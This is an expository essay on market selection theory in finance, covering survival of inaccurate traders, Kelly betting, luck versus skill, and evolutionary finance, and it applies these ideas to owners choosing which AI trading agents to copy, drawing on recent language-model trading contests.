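The loss is small but never stops growing. After $t$ rounds, a learner with $d$ unknown parameters trails an agent that knew the truth from the start by about $(d/2)\ln t$ nats. With logarithmic utility, one extra parameter therefore reduces an agent's relative wealth by a factor roughly proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, or about a hundredfold over 10,000 rounds. The survival index doesn't capture this because the average loss per round tends to zero.

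An agent that starts with the right answer has an advantage that no learner can make up. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) describes two investors who both have to estimate the economy's growth rate. Both survive, however biased or vague their initial guesses. But if one of them knows the rate exactly, the other vanishes, even though that investor's estimate also converges to the true rate. A simple model helps only when it is right. If rain did depend on the previous day's weather, an agent that ignored this would lose a fixed amount per round on average, and would vanish much faster than an agent with an extra parameter does when that parameter is unnecessary.

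Copying successful traders instead of learning can lead to ruin. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, considers two equally inaccurate traders that keep overtaking each other, and a third that adopts the beliefs of whichever is ahead. The imitator can switch only after the lead has changed, so until then it holds the beliefs that are losing money. These delays recur forever and the losses add up, so the imitator vanishes even if trading is free. Comparing it with only one of the other traders would not reveal this, because it loses to each at different times.

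### When nobody can bet against the error

C can profit from B's mistake only because it can bet directly on rain. In an incomplete market, traders can't make some bets of this kind, and Blume and Easley's 2006 paper shows that accurate traders can then lose to inaccurate ones. Their later survey contains an example simple enough to work through by hand.

Two traders save by buying the only available asset from a third. The asset doubles their money every round. The realist knows this, but the optimist always expects its money to triple. Both have a relative risk aversion of one half and the same very low discount factor, about 0.35, chosen to simplify the algebra. Each trader then saves a fraction of its wealth equal to one eighth of the gross return it expects, so the realist saves 25% and the optimist 37.5%. Both earn the same return on their savings because there is only one asset, so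 the optimist's wealth grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to the realist's every round. If they start with equal wealth, the realist's share of their joint wealth is 40% after one round and below 2% after ten.

The realist sensibly saves the amount that suits its preferences, and it would take the optimist's money if it could bet on the size of the return. Blume and Easley built a more elaborate version in which the optimist does not survive once such bets are added.

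Optimism helps in this example because both traders tolerate risk well, and such traders save more when they expect a higher return. Traders with a relative risk aversion above one do the opposite, so a pessimist would save more than a realist. With logarithmic utility, expected returns have no effect on saving. This fits Sandroni's observation, reported by Blume and Easley, that selection favours accurate traders with logarithmic utility even in incomplete markets. Blume and Easley also cite another example, by Beker and Chattopadhyay, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs is driven out of a market whose only assets are money and one risky security.

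### Overconfidence as a cure for caution

Financial economists call investors who trade on mistaken beliefs noise traders. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, argued that these investors can come to own most of the market. In their model, noise traders misjudge how much returns vary, and those who underestimate the risk buy more of the risky asset and earn a higher average return for bearing it. They take too much risk by their own standards and consume more, but the probability that they eventually hold a high share of the wealth is still close to one.

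A mistake can help a trader's wealth grow because rational investors don't usually try to maximise growth. In the earlier even-money bet with a two-thirds chance of winning, the Kelly rule is to stake a third of the gambler's wealth. A well-informed gambler with a relative risk aversion of three would stake only 11.5%, and its wealth would grow by 0.032 nats a round. An equally cautious gambler that wrongly put the chance of winning at 80% would stake 22.7%, because its overconfidence partly offsets its caution. Its wealth would grow by 0.051 nats a round, close to the maximum of 0.057. The well-informed gambler is still better off by its own preferences, since it would rather take less risk than grow faster.

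De Long and colleagues assumed that noise traders do not affect prices, but Blume and Easley object that this assumption cannot hold indefinitely. If noise traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and accurate traders might be able to profit from those errors. The objection is serious because the overconfident gambler in a betting pool gets worse odds as it bets more.

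Blume and Easley also reject De Long and colleagues' argument that noise traders survive as a group even if each one is likely to fail. If a million agents like D each bet at even odds on the weather in a different town, their wealth grows by 12% a round on average, although a typical agent's wealth shrinks. The average depends on a few agents that see rain in about 86% of rounds. After 90 rounds, fewer than one agent in a million has been that lucky, so the group's total wealth can't be expected to keep pace with the calculated average. With an infinite number of agents, some are always lucky enough, and De Long and colleagues let the number of traders go to infinity before letting time pass. But any real market has a fixed number of traders, and with a fixed number, the noise traders' combined share tends to zero in Blume and Easley's version of the model.

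An accurate trader can vanish even when prices adjust. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models a rational trader and one that misjudges the growth rate of dividends. Both hold shares and bonds, trade continuously at prices that reflect both their views, and consume only on a distant final date. If their relative risk aversion is above one, a moderate optimist survives and the rational trader vanishes. A pessimist or an extreme optimist vanishes instead.

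The range of useful optimism can be wide. With a relative risk aversion of two and dividend volatility of 15% a year, it covers any overestimate of annual growth up to 4.5 percentage points. Traders in Kogan and colleagues' model can't change how much they save along the way, so they can't make up for a slow-growing portfolio by spending less, as traders in Sandroni's model can.

### Growing economies

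The proof that inaccurate traders vanish needed a ceiling on total consumption. Without one, an accurate trader's marginal utility can also fall towards zero, and the argument breaks down. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy and found that survival depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and accuracy. Blume and Easley derive a version of the index for this case. If the economy grows by $g$ nats a round, it becomes

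$$\hat S_i=\ln\beta_i-D(p\,\|\,b_i)+(1-\gamma_i)\,g.$$

Suppose that B and C are equally patient and the economy grows by 0.02 nats a round, or about 2%. B has logarithmic utility, so the new term is zero and B loses only the 0.0201 from its error. C makes no error but loses 0.04 because its relative risk aversion is three. B therefore drives C out. In a shrinking economy, the same risk aversion would help C.

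Blume and Easley point out that the name "risk aversion" is misleading here, because the same thing would happen if the future held no risk. In these utility functions, $\gamma$ also measures how much a trader dislikes uneven consumption over time. A trader with a high $\gamma$ that expects to be richer later wants to spend some of that wealth now, so it saves less. In Yan's model, inaccurate traders can't survive if everyone has the same preferences.

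Kogan and colleagues' 2009 paper shows that an inaccurate trader can survive even when all traders have identical preferences, if relative risk aversion rises without limit as traders get richer. Suppose that, above a low level of consumption, marginal utility falls by the same percentage for each extra unit consumed. B's error then puts C's consumption ahead by a number of units, rather than by a multiple as before. With an error of 0.0201 nats a round, C might be ahead by about 20 units after 1,000 rounds. But if total consumption started at two units and grew by 1% a round, it would by then be about 42,000 units, so the gap would be negligible, and B's share tends to one half.

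The paper also shows that if beliefs keep diverging, accuracy does win whenever either total consumption or relative risk aversion stays within bounds. Kogan and colleagues call constant relative risk aversion a knife-edge case. In a family of steadily growing economies, they find that the inaccurate trader vanishes if relative risk aversion is constant or falls with wealth, but survives if it rises, however slowly. Economists often assume constant relative risk aversion because it is easy to work with, so some of their support for the market selection hypothesis may come from that assumption.

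The market selection hypothesis can also fail under recursive preferences, which separate a trader's dislike of risk from its dislike of uneven consumption over time. Such a trader can be wary of gambles and still willing to save heavily when it expects high returns. Massari's 2017 paper cites work by Borovička on this broader class of preferences. The usual proof fails because the value of consuming more now also depends on what the trader expects later. An error can therefore change saving and investment in ways that the survival index leaves out.

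### Lucky traders in a crowd

The results for complete markets also assume a fixed, finite number of traders, so the most accurate can eventually accumulate far more wealth than the rest. Massari's 2014 paper considers a market with a continuum of traders, which approximates a crowd so large that many strategies remain hard to tell apart.

His market contains two groups with equal patience and risk aversion. The unskilled traders each hold a fixed belief about the chance of rain, and together these beliefs cover every possible value. The skilled traders all start with no opinion and learn by Bayes' rule. If relative risk aversion is above one, the skilled group takes over. If it is exactly one, both groups survive. If it is below one, the skilled group vanishes, regardless of the weather.

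Saving is again the reason. Each unskilled trader is sure that most prices are wrong and that it can profit from them. Traders with low risk aversion save more when they see such opportunities. As a group, the unskilled traders spread their bets as the skilled ones do, but they have more to bet. With a relative risk aversion of one half, the ratio of the skilled group's wealth to the unskilled group's falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

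The skilled traders can lose even if their beliefs are exactly right. Suppose the chance of rain is drawn at random before the first round, with every value equally likely, and nobody sees the result. The skilled traders' forecasts are then the best anyone could make from the evidence. But some unskilled traders, whom nobody could have identified in advance, happened to believe nearly the right number from the start, and they end up with the money.

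Prices are still accurate, because an unskilled trader gets rich only if its belief fits the actual weather about as well as the truth does. The beliefs with the most money behind them are therefore close to correct. Massari presents this as support for part of Friedman's argument. In such a market, accurate prices are very weak evidence that the traders setting them are skilled.

### Influence without wealth

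In the betting pool, an agent's influence on the price is proportional to its wealth, so an agent whose wealth vanishes stops affecting the price. Kogan and colleagues (2006) showed that this is not true in general, because irrational traders can influence prices even when their wealth has become negligible.

Their 2004 draft illustrates this with a market that lasts one round. A share pays a random dividend between zero and one, and a bond always pays one. If everyone has logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, the share costs half as much as the bond. Then a newcomer with very little money buys nearly all the consumption available in the rare cases where the dividend is close to zero. Everyone else now has almost nothing to consume in those cases and will pay a great deal for anything that pays out in them. The bond still pays one in those cases while the share pays almost nothing, so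 the share's price falls to about a quarter of the bond's, however little money the newcomer has.

The effect can last a long time. In another example from the draft, a pessimist underestimates dividend growth in an economy that runs for 400 years. By year 150, the rational trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, but the share's expected return per unit of risk is still about 0.45 over a wide range of conditions, compared with 0.15 if the pessimist had never existed. The pessimist does this without extreme borrowing, by holding fewer shares than the rational trader for many years, which amounts to a large bet on very bad outcomes.

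How common this is depends on what counts as influence. Kogan and colleagues (2009) count only effects on the prices of claims on single outcomes, which leaves out some effects on long-lived assets. By that stricter standard, an inaccurate trader loses its influence whenever relative risk aversion or total consumption is bounded. Outside those cases, influence depends on how much the trader's share of consumption fluctuates, not on how large it is, and neither survival nor influence guarantees the other.

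### Owners decide what AI agents save

An AI agent's saving rate is the fraction of its wealth that its owner leaves in the account after withdrawing profit and paying the bills, since the agent has no consumption of its own to postpone. If the agents bet in proportion to their beliefs, the survival index still works with this fraction in place of the discount factor. An owner who withdraws 4% of the balance every round handicaps an accurate agent as much as impatience handicapped C. A rival whose owner withdraws only 2% can assign even odds to every event and still accumulate more wealth.

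Other parts of the theory change more when an owner controls withdrawals. Attitude to risk didn't affect survival because each trader chose both its bets and its saving to suit the same preferences. D survived by saving more than B, which it can't do if its owner withdraws a fixed fraction every round. The earlier result for equal saving rates then applies, and D loses to B. If the owner withdraws nothing until a final date, the closest model is the one in which traders consume only at the end. In that model, moderate optimism could be an advantage for agents that are otherwise too cautious.

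Fixed withdrawals also remove some of the ways inaccurate traders survive. The optimist in the market with one asset won by saving more, and growth hurt cautious traders by making them save less. Neither can happen if owners set the same saving rate for all agents. Incomplete markets are still a problem. An agent in a prediction market can bet against a rival's forecast. An agent that sells translations or legal research may gain customers when a competitor makes mistakes, but it usually can't bet that the competitor is overconfident.

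An inaccurate trader can also survive if its owner adds money. Friedman acknowledged this about firms when he wrote that a badly run business could stay alive on outside resources. In the rain market, B loses 0.0201 nats a round to an equally thrifty C, so an owner could cancel the effect of B's error by adding about 2% to its account each round. A technology company that subsidises its own trading agent to win market share could easily spend more than that.

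Withdrawals can eventually bankrupt even a profitable agent. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms try to maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay, with later dividends counting for less. Such a firm does best by capping its reserves and paying out the rest. But a long enough run of losses will bankrupt any firm with capped reserves, and over an unlimited time such a run is almost certain. Firms that keep more of their earnings have a chance of lasting forever. An owner who withdraws every dollar above $10,000 from an agent's account may be making the most of that agent, but many years later the agents still trading will mostly belong to owners who withdrew less.

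## Risk-taking and luck

An agent that forecasts well, like agent D, can lose to its rivals by staking too much. Suppose it can make an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time, as C could on rain when the price was 50%. Under the Kelly rule it stakes 20% of its wealth, which grows by an average of 0.0201 nats a round. If it stakes 40%, its wealth shrinks by an average of 0.0024 nats a round. If it stakes everything, it doubles its money with each win and goes broke at its first loss. The 20% stake beats the other two in the long run, but an owner who picks winners early will often find the larger stakes ahead.

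### The leaders after ten rounds are gamblers

Suppose that 1,000 agents bet all their wealth each round and another 1,000 bet 20% of theirs. After ten rounds, about 994 of the all-in agents are broke. The other six or so have won every round, and each has 1,024 times its original wealth. A 20% bettor that wins every round has only about 6.2 times its original wealth. If an owner then copies the five richest agents, all five will be all-in agents in about 72% of trials, and at least three will be in about 94%.

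By round 40, the chance that any of the 1,000 all-in agents is still solvent is about one in 750,000. An owner who waits until then will copy only agents that bet 20%.

Waiting 40 rounds removes only the most extreme gamblers, though. Suppose the rivals stake 40% of their wealth on each bet instead of all of it. About six agents in a thousand win at least 32 of their 40 bets. With exactly 32 wins, a 20% bettor has about 57 times its original wealth and a 40% bettor has about 800 times. The larger stake does better whenever an agent wins more than about 65% of its bets, and in a group of 1,000, a few agents stay that lucky for hundreds of rounds. The 40% bettors would fill most of the top five places until about round 700, although the typical one loses money throughout.

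If an agent has won a fraction $h$ of its bets, the best stake in hindsight was $2h-1$, which is the Kelly stake for an agent whose true chance of winning is $h$. An owner who copies the top half per cent picks agents with an unusually high $h$, and so favours the stake that was best for agents that lucky. That stake is 100% after ten rounds, 60% after 40, 28% after 1,000 and 23% after 10,000.

The owner could instead compare the median agent of each type. After ten rounds, the median 20% bettor has 1.22 times its original wealth, the median 40% bettor has 0.98 times, and the median all-in agent has nothing. This ranking already matches the long-run one. Comparing averages reverses it, because the six or so lucky survivors raise the all-in average to 6.2 times the original wealth, compared with 1.5 times for the 20% bettors.

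Gamblers can take over permanently if the owner keeps restarting the contest. Suppose the owner replaces the whole population every ten rounds with copies of the top five agents, each with fresh capital. The population soon consists almost entirely of all-in agents, although 99.4% of them go broke in every generation.

### When somebody else bears the losses

An owner can usually lose no more than the money in the agent's account. This limited liability makes some bad bets attractive to the owner. Suppose an owner puts in $100, and the agent borrows $200 more and stakes all $300 on an even-money bet with a 30% chance of winning. The owner gains $300 on a win and loses $100 on a loss, for an average gain of $20, while the lender loses $140 on average. Ranking agents by final balance also leaves out the lender's loss, because an agent that loses the full $300 and an agent that loses only its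 owner's $100 both finish at zero.

Gambling looks even better when owners replace lost capital. If an owner gives every bankrupt all-in agent a new stake of the original size, about six in every 1,000 will have won their last ten bets whenever the owner checks, and each of those will hold at least 1,024 times that stake. These winners still lead the ranking at round 40, and the best of the agents that bet 20% of their capital catch up only at around round 100. Each all-in agent needs a new stake in 40% of rounds, but its current balance doesn't include that cost.

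Fees on gains have a similar effect on human fund managers. A manager with no skill could stake the whole fund each year, at a fair price, on an event with a 10-in-11 chance of happening. If the event happens, the fund gains 10%, and if it doesn't, the fund loses everything. The investors' expected gain before fees is zero. With a fee of 20% of gains, the manager of a $1 million fund earns $20,000 in the first good year. The chance of five good years in a row is 62%. Until a bad year comes, nobody can distinguish this record from that of a skilled manager who reliably earns 10%.

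*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2008) uses an argument of this kind to show that unskilled managers can exploit any fee structure that doesn't penalize poor performance. They can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled managers. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) finds that unskilled managers still capture a substantial part of the fees when investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or impose outright penalties. Foster and Young conclude that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies.

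An owner who copies agents based on their returns faces the same problem, even though the agents collect no fees. Comparing medians would expose the all-in bettor but not this manager, whose typical record shows no loss until the eighth year. If the disaster were rarer, the typical record would go longer without a loss. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* describes strategies with very rare and large losses as especially well suited to disguising luck as skill. If a few prompts in a population happen to produce such trades, they will rank near the top in most short trials. Unlike most hedge fund investors, though, the owner of a software agent can usually inspect every position it takes.

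### Why a profit maximiser may not last

An agent can also fail because its owner withdraws too much. The dividend-maximising firm described earlier is sure to go bankrupt eventually for this reason. In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) also asked whether a firm has to maximise dividends to raise money from investors. They found many policies that let a firm survive longer and still earn positive expected profits and attract investors.

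Withdrawals can greatly affect whether an agent survives. For example, suppose an agent starts with $10 and in each round gains $1 with a 60% chance or loses $1 with a 40% chance. If its owner never withdraws money, the agent has a 1.7% chance of ever going broke. If the owner withdraws every dollar above $10, the agent is certain to go broke eventually, after about 800 rounds on average. By then the owner has collected about $170 on average, which may be a good return on $10.

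Dutta and Radner's result contradicts Friedman's claim that surviving firms act as if they maximised profit, at least when profit means expected discounted dividends. Long survival is therefore poor evidence that a firm or an AI agent has earned as much as possible for its owner.

### How long skill takes to show

An owner who wants to copy skill has to wait until the record is long enough to rule out luck. Let $s$ be an agent's average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Investors call this return-to-risk ratio the Sharpe ratio. After $n$ years, the standard error of the average return is the yearly standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. The usual test of whether the average differs from zero, the t-statistic, is therefore about

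$$t=s\sqrt{n}.$$

A common standard of evidence is a t-statistic of 2. An agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach an expected score of 2, while an agent with a ratio of 1 needs four years and one with a ratio of 2 needs one year. After 16 years, the first agent still has only about an even chance of passing the test, because 2 is its expected score. Comparing the agent with an unskilled one at the same level of risk doubles the time needed if their returns are independent, because both records contain noise.

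Having many agents makes it harder to identify the skilled ones. About one unskilled agent in 44 passes the test by luck, so an owner who tests 100 unskilled agents should expect two or three to look skilled.

Making more independent bets helps distinguish an agent's skill from luck, but recording its results more often does not. An agent that wins 60% of even-money bets, with equal stakes, reaches a t-statistic of 2 after about 96 bets, whether they take an hour or a decade. Dividing a year of results into 252 trading days gives more observations, but each has a smaller average return and relatively more noise, so the t-statistic stays the same.

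Forecasting contests face the same difficulty. *Foresight Arena* (2026) is a benchmark that measures an agent's edge as the difference between the market's squared error and the agent's. If the agent forecasts $p$, the market price is $b$ and the true probability is $q$, then the standard error of this edge over $n$ similar questions is

$$\frac{2\,|b-p|\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

An agent that repeats the market price reveals nothing about its skill. A bolder forecast reveals more but also adds more noise. By this formula, an agent that correctly forecasts 60% when the market price is 50% needs about 384 resolved questions to reach a t-statistic of 2.

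Reinvestment typically gives a skilled agent most of the money only at about the time when a statistical test could first detect its skill. If the agent has an annual Sharpe ratio of $s$ and follows the Kelly rule, its wealth grows faster than cash by about $s^2/2$ nats a year. Its expected t-statistic reaches 2 after $4/s^2$ years, when its advantage is 2 nats, whatever the value of $s$. If it started with the same wealth as an agent that held cash, it then has about 88% of their combined wealth.

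Yan similarly found that selection against inaccurate traders was "excessively slow" when he put realistic numbers into his model. In a simpler model, suppose dividends have a volatility of 15% a year, and a trader with logarithmic utility overestimates their annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. On average, it loses 0.005 nats a year relative to an equally patient trader with correct beliefs. If the two start with equal wealth, the inaccurate trader's share falls to 10% after about 440 years in the median case. After a century, it still has a 31% chance of being the wealthier of the two.

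### Live contests between language models

Since 2025, several groups have put language models into trading contests, some with real money. Their results resemble what an owner would see when choosing which agent to copy.

In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced Agent Market Arena, where agents manage simulated portfolios at live prices. They combined four agent designs with five models and had each combination trade two stocks (Tesla and BioMarin) and two cryptocurrencies (bitcoin and ether). Once a day, each agent chose to buy, sell or hold a single asset, and selling meant betting that its price would fall. The first results cover August and September 2025.

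*StockBench* uses past prices instead. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each model $100,000 in simulated money to trade 20 large American stocks over 82 trading days. They ran every model three times and averaged the results.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research lab Nof1, six models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000 of real money. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with $12,231 and OpenAI's GPT-5 finished last with $4,126. DeepSeek's model was at one point up by more than $13,000 but finished only $489 ahead.

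The next season, numbered 1.5, moved to American technology stocks, with a total of $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). Eight models each traded under four sets of instructions. Season 1.5 appears to be the latest, since an article on the Chinese news site Sina, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), listed only two seasons in late November 2026.

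In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. They limited each position to 15% of the account because they feared that models would otherwise stake everything on one trade and drop out.

The last column of the table gives the yearly return-to-risk ratio an agent would need to reach a t-statistic of 2 by the end of the contest.

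| Contest | Dates | Capital per agent | Range of returns | Risk | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Market Arena | Aug–Sep 2025 | Equal, simulated | −38.7% to +40.8% | Annual volatility of 20–51% on Tesla | 4.9 |
| StockBench | Mar–Jun 2025, replayed | $100,000, simulated | −2.8% to +2.5% | Largest falls of 11–15% | 3.5 |
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | 18 Oct–3 Nov 2025 | $10,000, real | −59% to +22% | One account gave back over $12,500 in profit | 9.6 |
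| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | Two weeks from Nov 2025 | $10,000, real | Best: +34.6% | Same model earned 0.5–34.6% under different instructions | 10.2 |
| Prediction Arena | Jan–Mar 2026 | $10,000, real | −30.8% to −16.0% | Largest falls of 16–31% | 5.1 |

Few professional investors sustain a ratio above 2, so none of these contests lasted long enough to detect ordinary skill.

### Do the rankings exceed chance?

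One result in Agent Market Arena does pass the test. InvestorAgent, the simplest design, gained 40.8% on Tesla with a ratio of 6.47 when running on GPT-4.1. But holding Tesla shares returned 46.9% with a ratio of 6.00, so the agent mostly profited from a rising stock.

Of the 20 combinations that Qian, Peng and colleagues tested, 16 beat buying and holding on BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell. Five did on ether, two on bitcoin and none on Tesla. These results contradict their conclusion that language-model agents consistently outperform buying and holding. An agent that is often out of the market, or betting against it, will produce this pattern without any skill at timing its trades.

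The five combinations that beat ether all used the same design, HedgeFundAgent. Its returns were identical under all five models, which suggests that the model didn't affect its trades. It gained 39.7% on ether but lost 29.2% on Tesla over the same two months, so an owner who tested it on only one of them would have copied or dropped it depending on which one they chose.

In *StockBench*, the gap of 5.3 percentage points between the best and worst models is too large to be explained by random variation in their answers. The order near the top is much less certain. Seven models finished between 1.9% and 2.5%, and one of them, Kimi K2, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across its three runs. The ranking also depended on the months chosen. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B came last in a falling market and first in a rising one. *StockBench* also ignores trading costs, as do many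 other tests. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of trading agents and found that only 47 reported explicit transaction costs.

Alpha Arena offers even less evidence of skill. Its first season lasted 16 days, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* notes that Grok, GPT and Gemini often bet on falling prices while Claude rarely did. The final ranking may therefore mostly reflect which way prices moved during that time. 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) reports that only xAI's Grok 4.20 made a profit in the second season. The news site Aigazine puts that model's returns at 34.59%, 3.66%, 1.93% and 0.48% under the four sets of instructions. If the same model can earn almost nothing or a third of its capital in the same fortnight, the return on one account is weak evidence of its skill.

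Prediction Arena allows a more direct test because its results cover two consecutive periods. In the first 34 days, the two worst models were Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 25.3%, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost 26.8%. Judging by their balances, they lost only about 7.0% and 5.4% over the next 23 days, the smallest losses of the six models. Grok 4.20 led the first period but lost about 16% in the second, so an owner who copied it after the first period would have done worse than one who copied Grok 4.1 Fast, the model in last place.

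Longer and broader comparisons gave similar results. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day contest, found that strong performance in one market did not carry over to others. In *FM-Bench* (2026), language models ran rival clubs in a simulated sports league for 20 seasons. The defending champion won again in only two of the 19 seasons after the first, and chance alone would produce about one repeat among 16 equal clubs.

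The strongest evidence comes from repeated runs of the same models. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) had six models trade 56 large stocks in 91 runs, which replayed three periods of the American stock market: a rally in 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. A single run can't rank most of these models, because the returns of two runs that differed only in their random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 rally were 8.7 points apart.

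Wang also split each return into the part earned by holding the market and certain styles of stock and the remainder, called alpha. No run had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in either direction was 1.79. The test could easily miss a modest skill because the standard error of a run's alpha was about 7.2% a year. But the average alpha across runs was −2.3% a year, so pooling them gives no evidence of skill either. The agents' trades also did about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same days.

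Most of Wang's models were small or mid-sized, so stronger ones might do better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine frontier models write trading strategies for Chinese stocks using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio split equally among all the stocks. The rankings in these contests may contain some information about skill, particularly about the weakest models, but they are far too noisy to show which of the leading agents an owner should copy.

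### Models differ more reliably in risk than in skill

Selection on luck alone would have no lasting effect, because a copy doesn't inherit its parent's luck. But it can inherit a tendency to take risks, and Wang's results suggest that models differ in this tendency even when their prompts prescribe no trading style. The usual measure of this risk-taking is market beta, the percentage by which a portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%.

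| Model | Beta in 2026 rally | Beta in 2022 fall | Beta in 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The first three models had higher betas than the other three in every period. On average, they also earned more in the two periods when the market rose (7.2% against 3.2% in 2026, and 18.7% against 6.3% in 2020) and lost more when it fell in 2022 (4.4% against 1.3%). An owner who copies the most profitable agents after a good year will therefore tend to copy those that hold more stock, which are likely to lose more the next time the market falls. The evidence is limited for the three Claude models, which each had only one run per period in this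 comparison.

These appetites for risk can change. At the market's peak in February 2020, the agents held an average of 69% of their money in stocks. They cut this to 14% by the low in March and had raised it to only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. They became cautious after the losses and so missed much of the recovery.

An owner can also directly change how much risk an agent takes. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt, telling it to hold 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or hostile. Its share in stocks fell by 30.3 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points. If only some agents in a population have such a rule, copying the most profitable agents in a rising market could remove it within a few generations, because agents without it would usually have earned more.

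## Trading strategies when prices depend on who holds the wealth

The agents in Wang's experiments traded at past prices, so their trades could not change share prices. That is realistic for one small account. But if an owner makes thousands of copies of a winning agent, the copies will all try to buy the same shares on the same day, pushing up the price they pay. Once agents hold enough money to move prices, the return on a strategy depends on which other strategies are in the market and how much wealth each controls.

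The betting pool already works this way, since its odds depend on the bets. Shares and bonds are harder to analyse because several can pay out at the same time.

### A market of fixed proportions

*Evolutionary Finance* (Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé, 2008) surveys models that extend the betting pool to assets of this kind. The models represent an investor only by its budget shares, the fractions of its wealth that it puts into each asset, and omit its beliefs and preferences. In the simplest case, these fractions stay fixed and only the wealth behind each strategy changes.

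Suppose a market has two assets, X and Y, which agents buy at the start of each round. The assets pay a total of $100 at the end of the round and then expire. In half of all rounds X pays $90 and Y pays $10, and in the other half each pays $50. Agent E has $20 and always puts 70% of its money into X, while agent F has $80 and splits it evenly. Together they spend $54 on X and $46 on Y. Those totals are the prices because the agents' money buys exactly the whole supply only at those prices, which economists call market clearing. E's $14 buys 25.9% of X and its $6 buys 13.0% of Y. It finishes the round with $24.64 if X pays $90, and with $19.48 if both assets pay $50.

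If F had put more of its money into X, E's $14 would have bought less. F is four times as rich as E, so each percentage point of F's budget affects prices four times as much as a percentage point of E's.

As in the betting pool, $w_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the wealth, $b_i(k)$ the fraction of its money in asset $k$, and $q(k)$ the asset's price as a fraction of all spending. Let $R(k)$ be the fraction of the total payoff that the asset turns out to pay. If all agents reinvest everything,

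$$q(k)=\sum_i w_i\,b_i(k),\qquad w_i'=w_i\sum_k \frac{b_i(k)}{q(k)}\,R(k).$$

In the betting pool, the entire payoff goes to one outcome, so $R$ is one for that outcome and zero for the rest. The formula for an agent's new share then reduces to the earlier one.

### The rule that survives

An agent survives in this market if it invests in proportion to each asset's expected share of the total payoff. X pays 90% of the total half the time and 50% otherwise, so its expected share is 70%. E follows the rule by putting 70% of its investment in X. In a betting pool, the same rule means betting in proportion to the true probabilities.

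The proof takes a few lines. Write $b^*(k)$ for the expected value of $R(k)$. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so the share of an agent that follows the rule changes by

$$\ln\frac{w'}{w}=\ln\sum_k R(k)\,\frac{b^*(k)}{q(k)}\;\ge\;\sum_k R(k)\ln\frac{b^*(k)}{q(k)}.$$

Averaging over the possible payoffs replaces $R(k)$ on the right side with $b^*(k)$, and the right side becomes $D(b^*\,\|\,q)$, the relative entropy between the rule and the current prices. Relative entropy is never negative, so the logarithm of the agent's share never falls on average, whatever its rivals do. The logarithm also can't rise above zero, because no share exceeds one. With probability one, a quantity with both properties converges to a finite limit, so the agent's share can't tend to zero. Zhitlukhin (2021), in *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with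 endogenous prices*, uses this kind of argument for a more general market, which also contains assets whose prices the agents can't affect.

By the same inequality, E gains on average as long as the prices differ from 70% and 30%. Its gains can stop only if the prices settle at those values, either because E owns nearly everything or because the other agents, taken together, invest as E does. Against F alone, E ends up with all the wealth. *Behavioral Equilibrium and Evolutionary Dynamics in Asset Markets* (Evstigneev, Hens and colleagues, 2020) reports that a surviving strategy exists under very general assumptions, and that any two such strategies become alike in the long run.

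Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2003), in *Evolutionary Stable Stock Markets*, found a similar result for ordinary shares, which don't expire after one payment and can be resold. A stock market is stable against newcomers if and only if its prices are proportional to the companies' expected relative dividends. At any other prices, some newcomer can gain wealth and thereby change the prices.

These results concern only relative prices. As Evstigneev and colleagues point out in their survey, the model can show that one asset is too expensive compared with another, but not that the whole market is too expensive.

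### What the rule takes for granted

E has to know how much each asset will pay on average, and the agents' trading must not change those payoffs. In Zhitlukhin's theorem, the assets whose prices depend on the agents all expire after one round, so nobody can profit by reselling them. Agents can't borrow to buy these assets or sell them short, and there are no trading costs.

Evstigneev and colleagues assume that all agents consume the same fraction of their wealth, so that no investor can win just by saving more. The optimist won that way in Blume and Easley's one-asset market.

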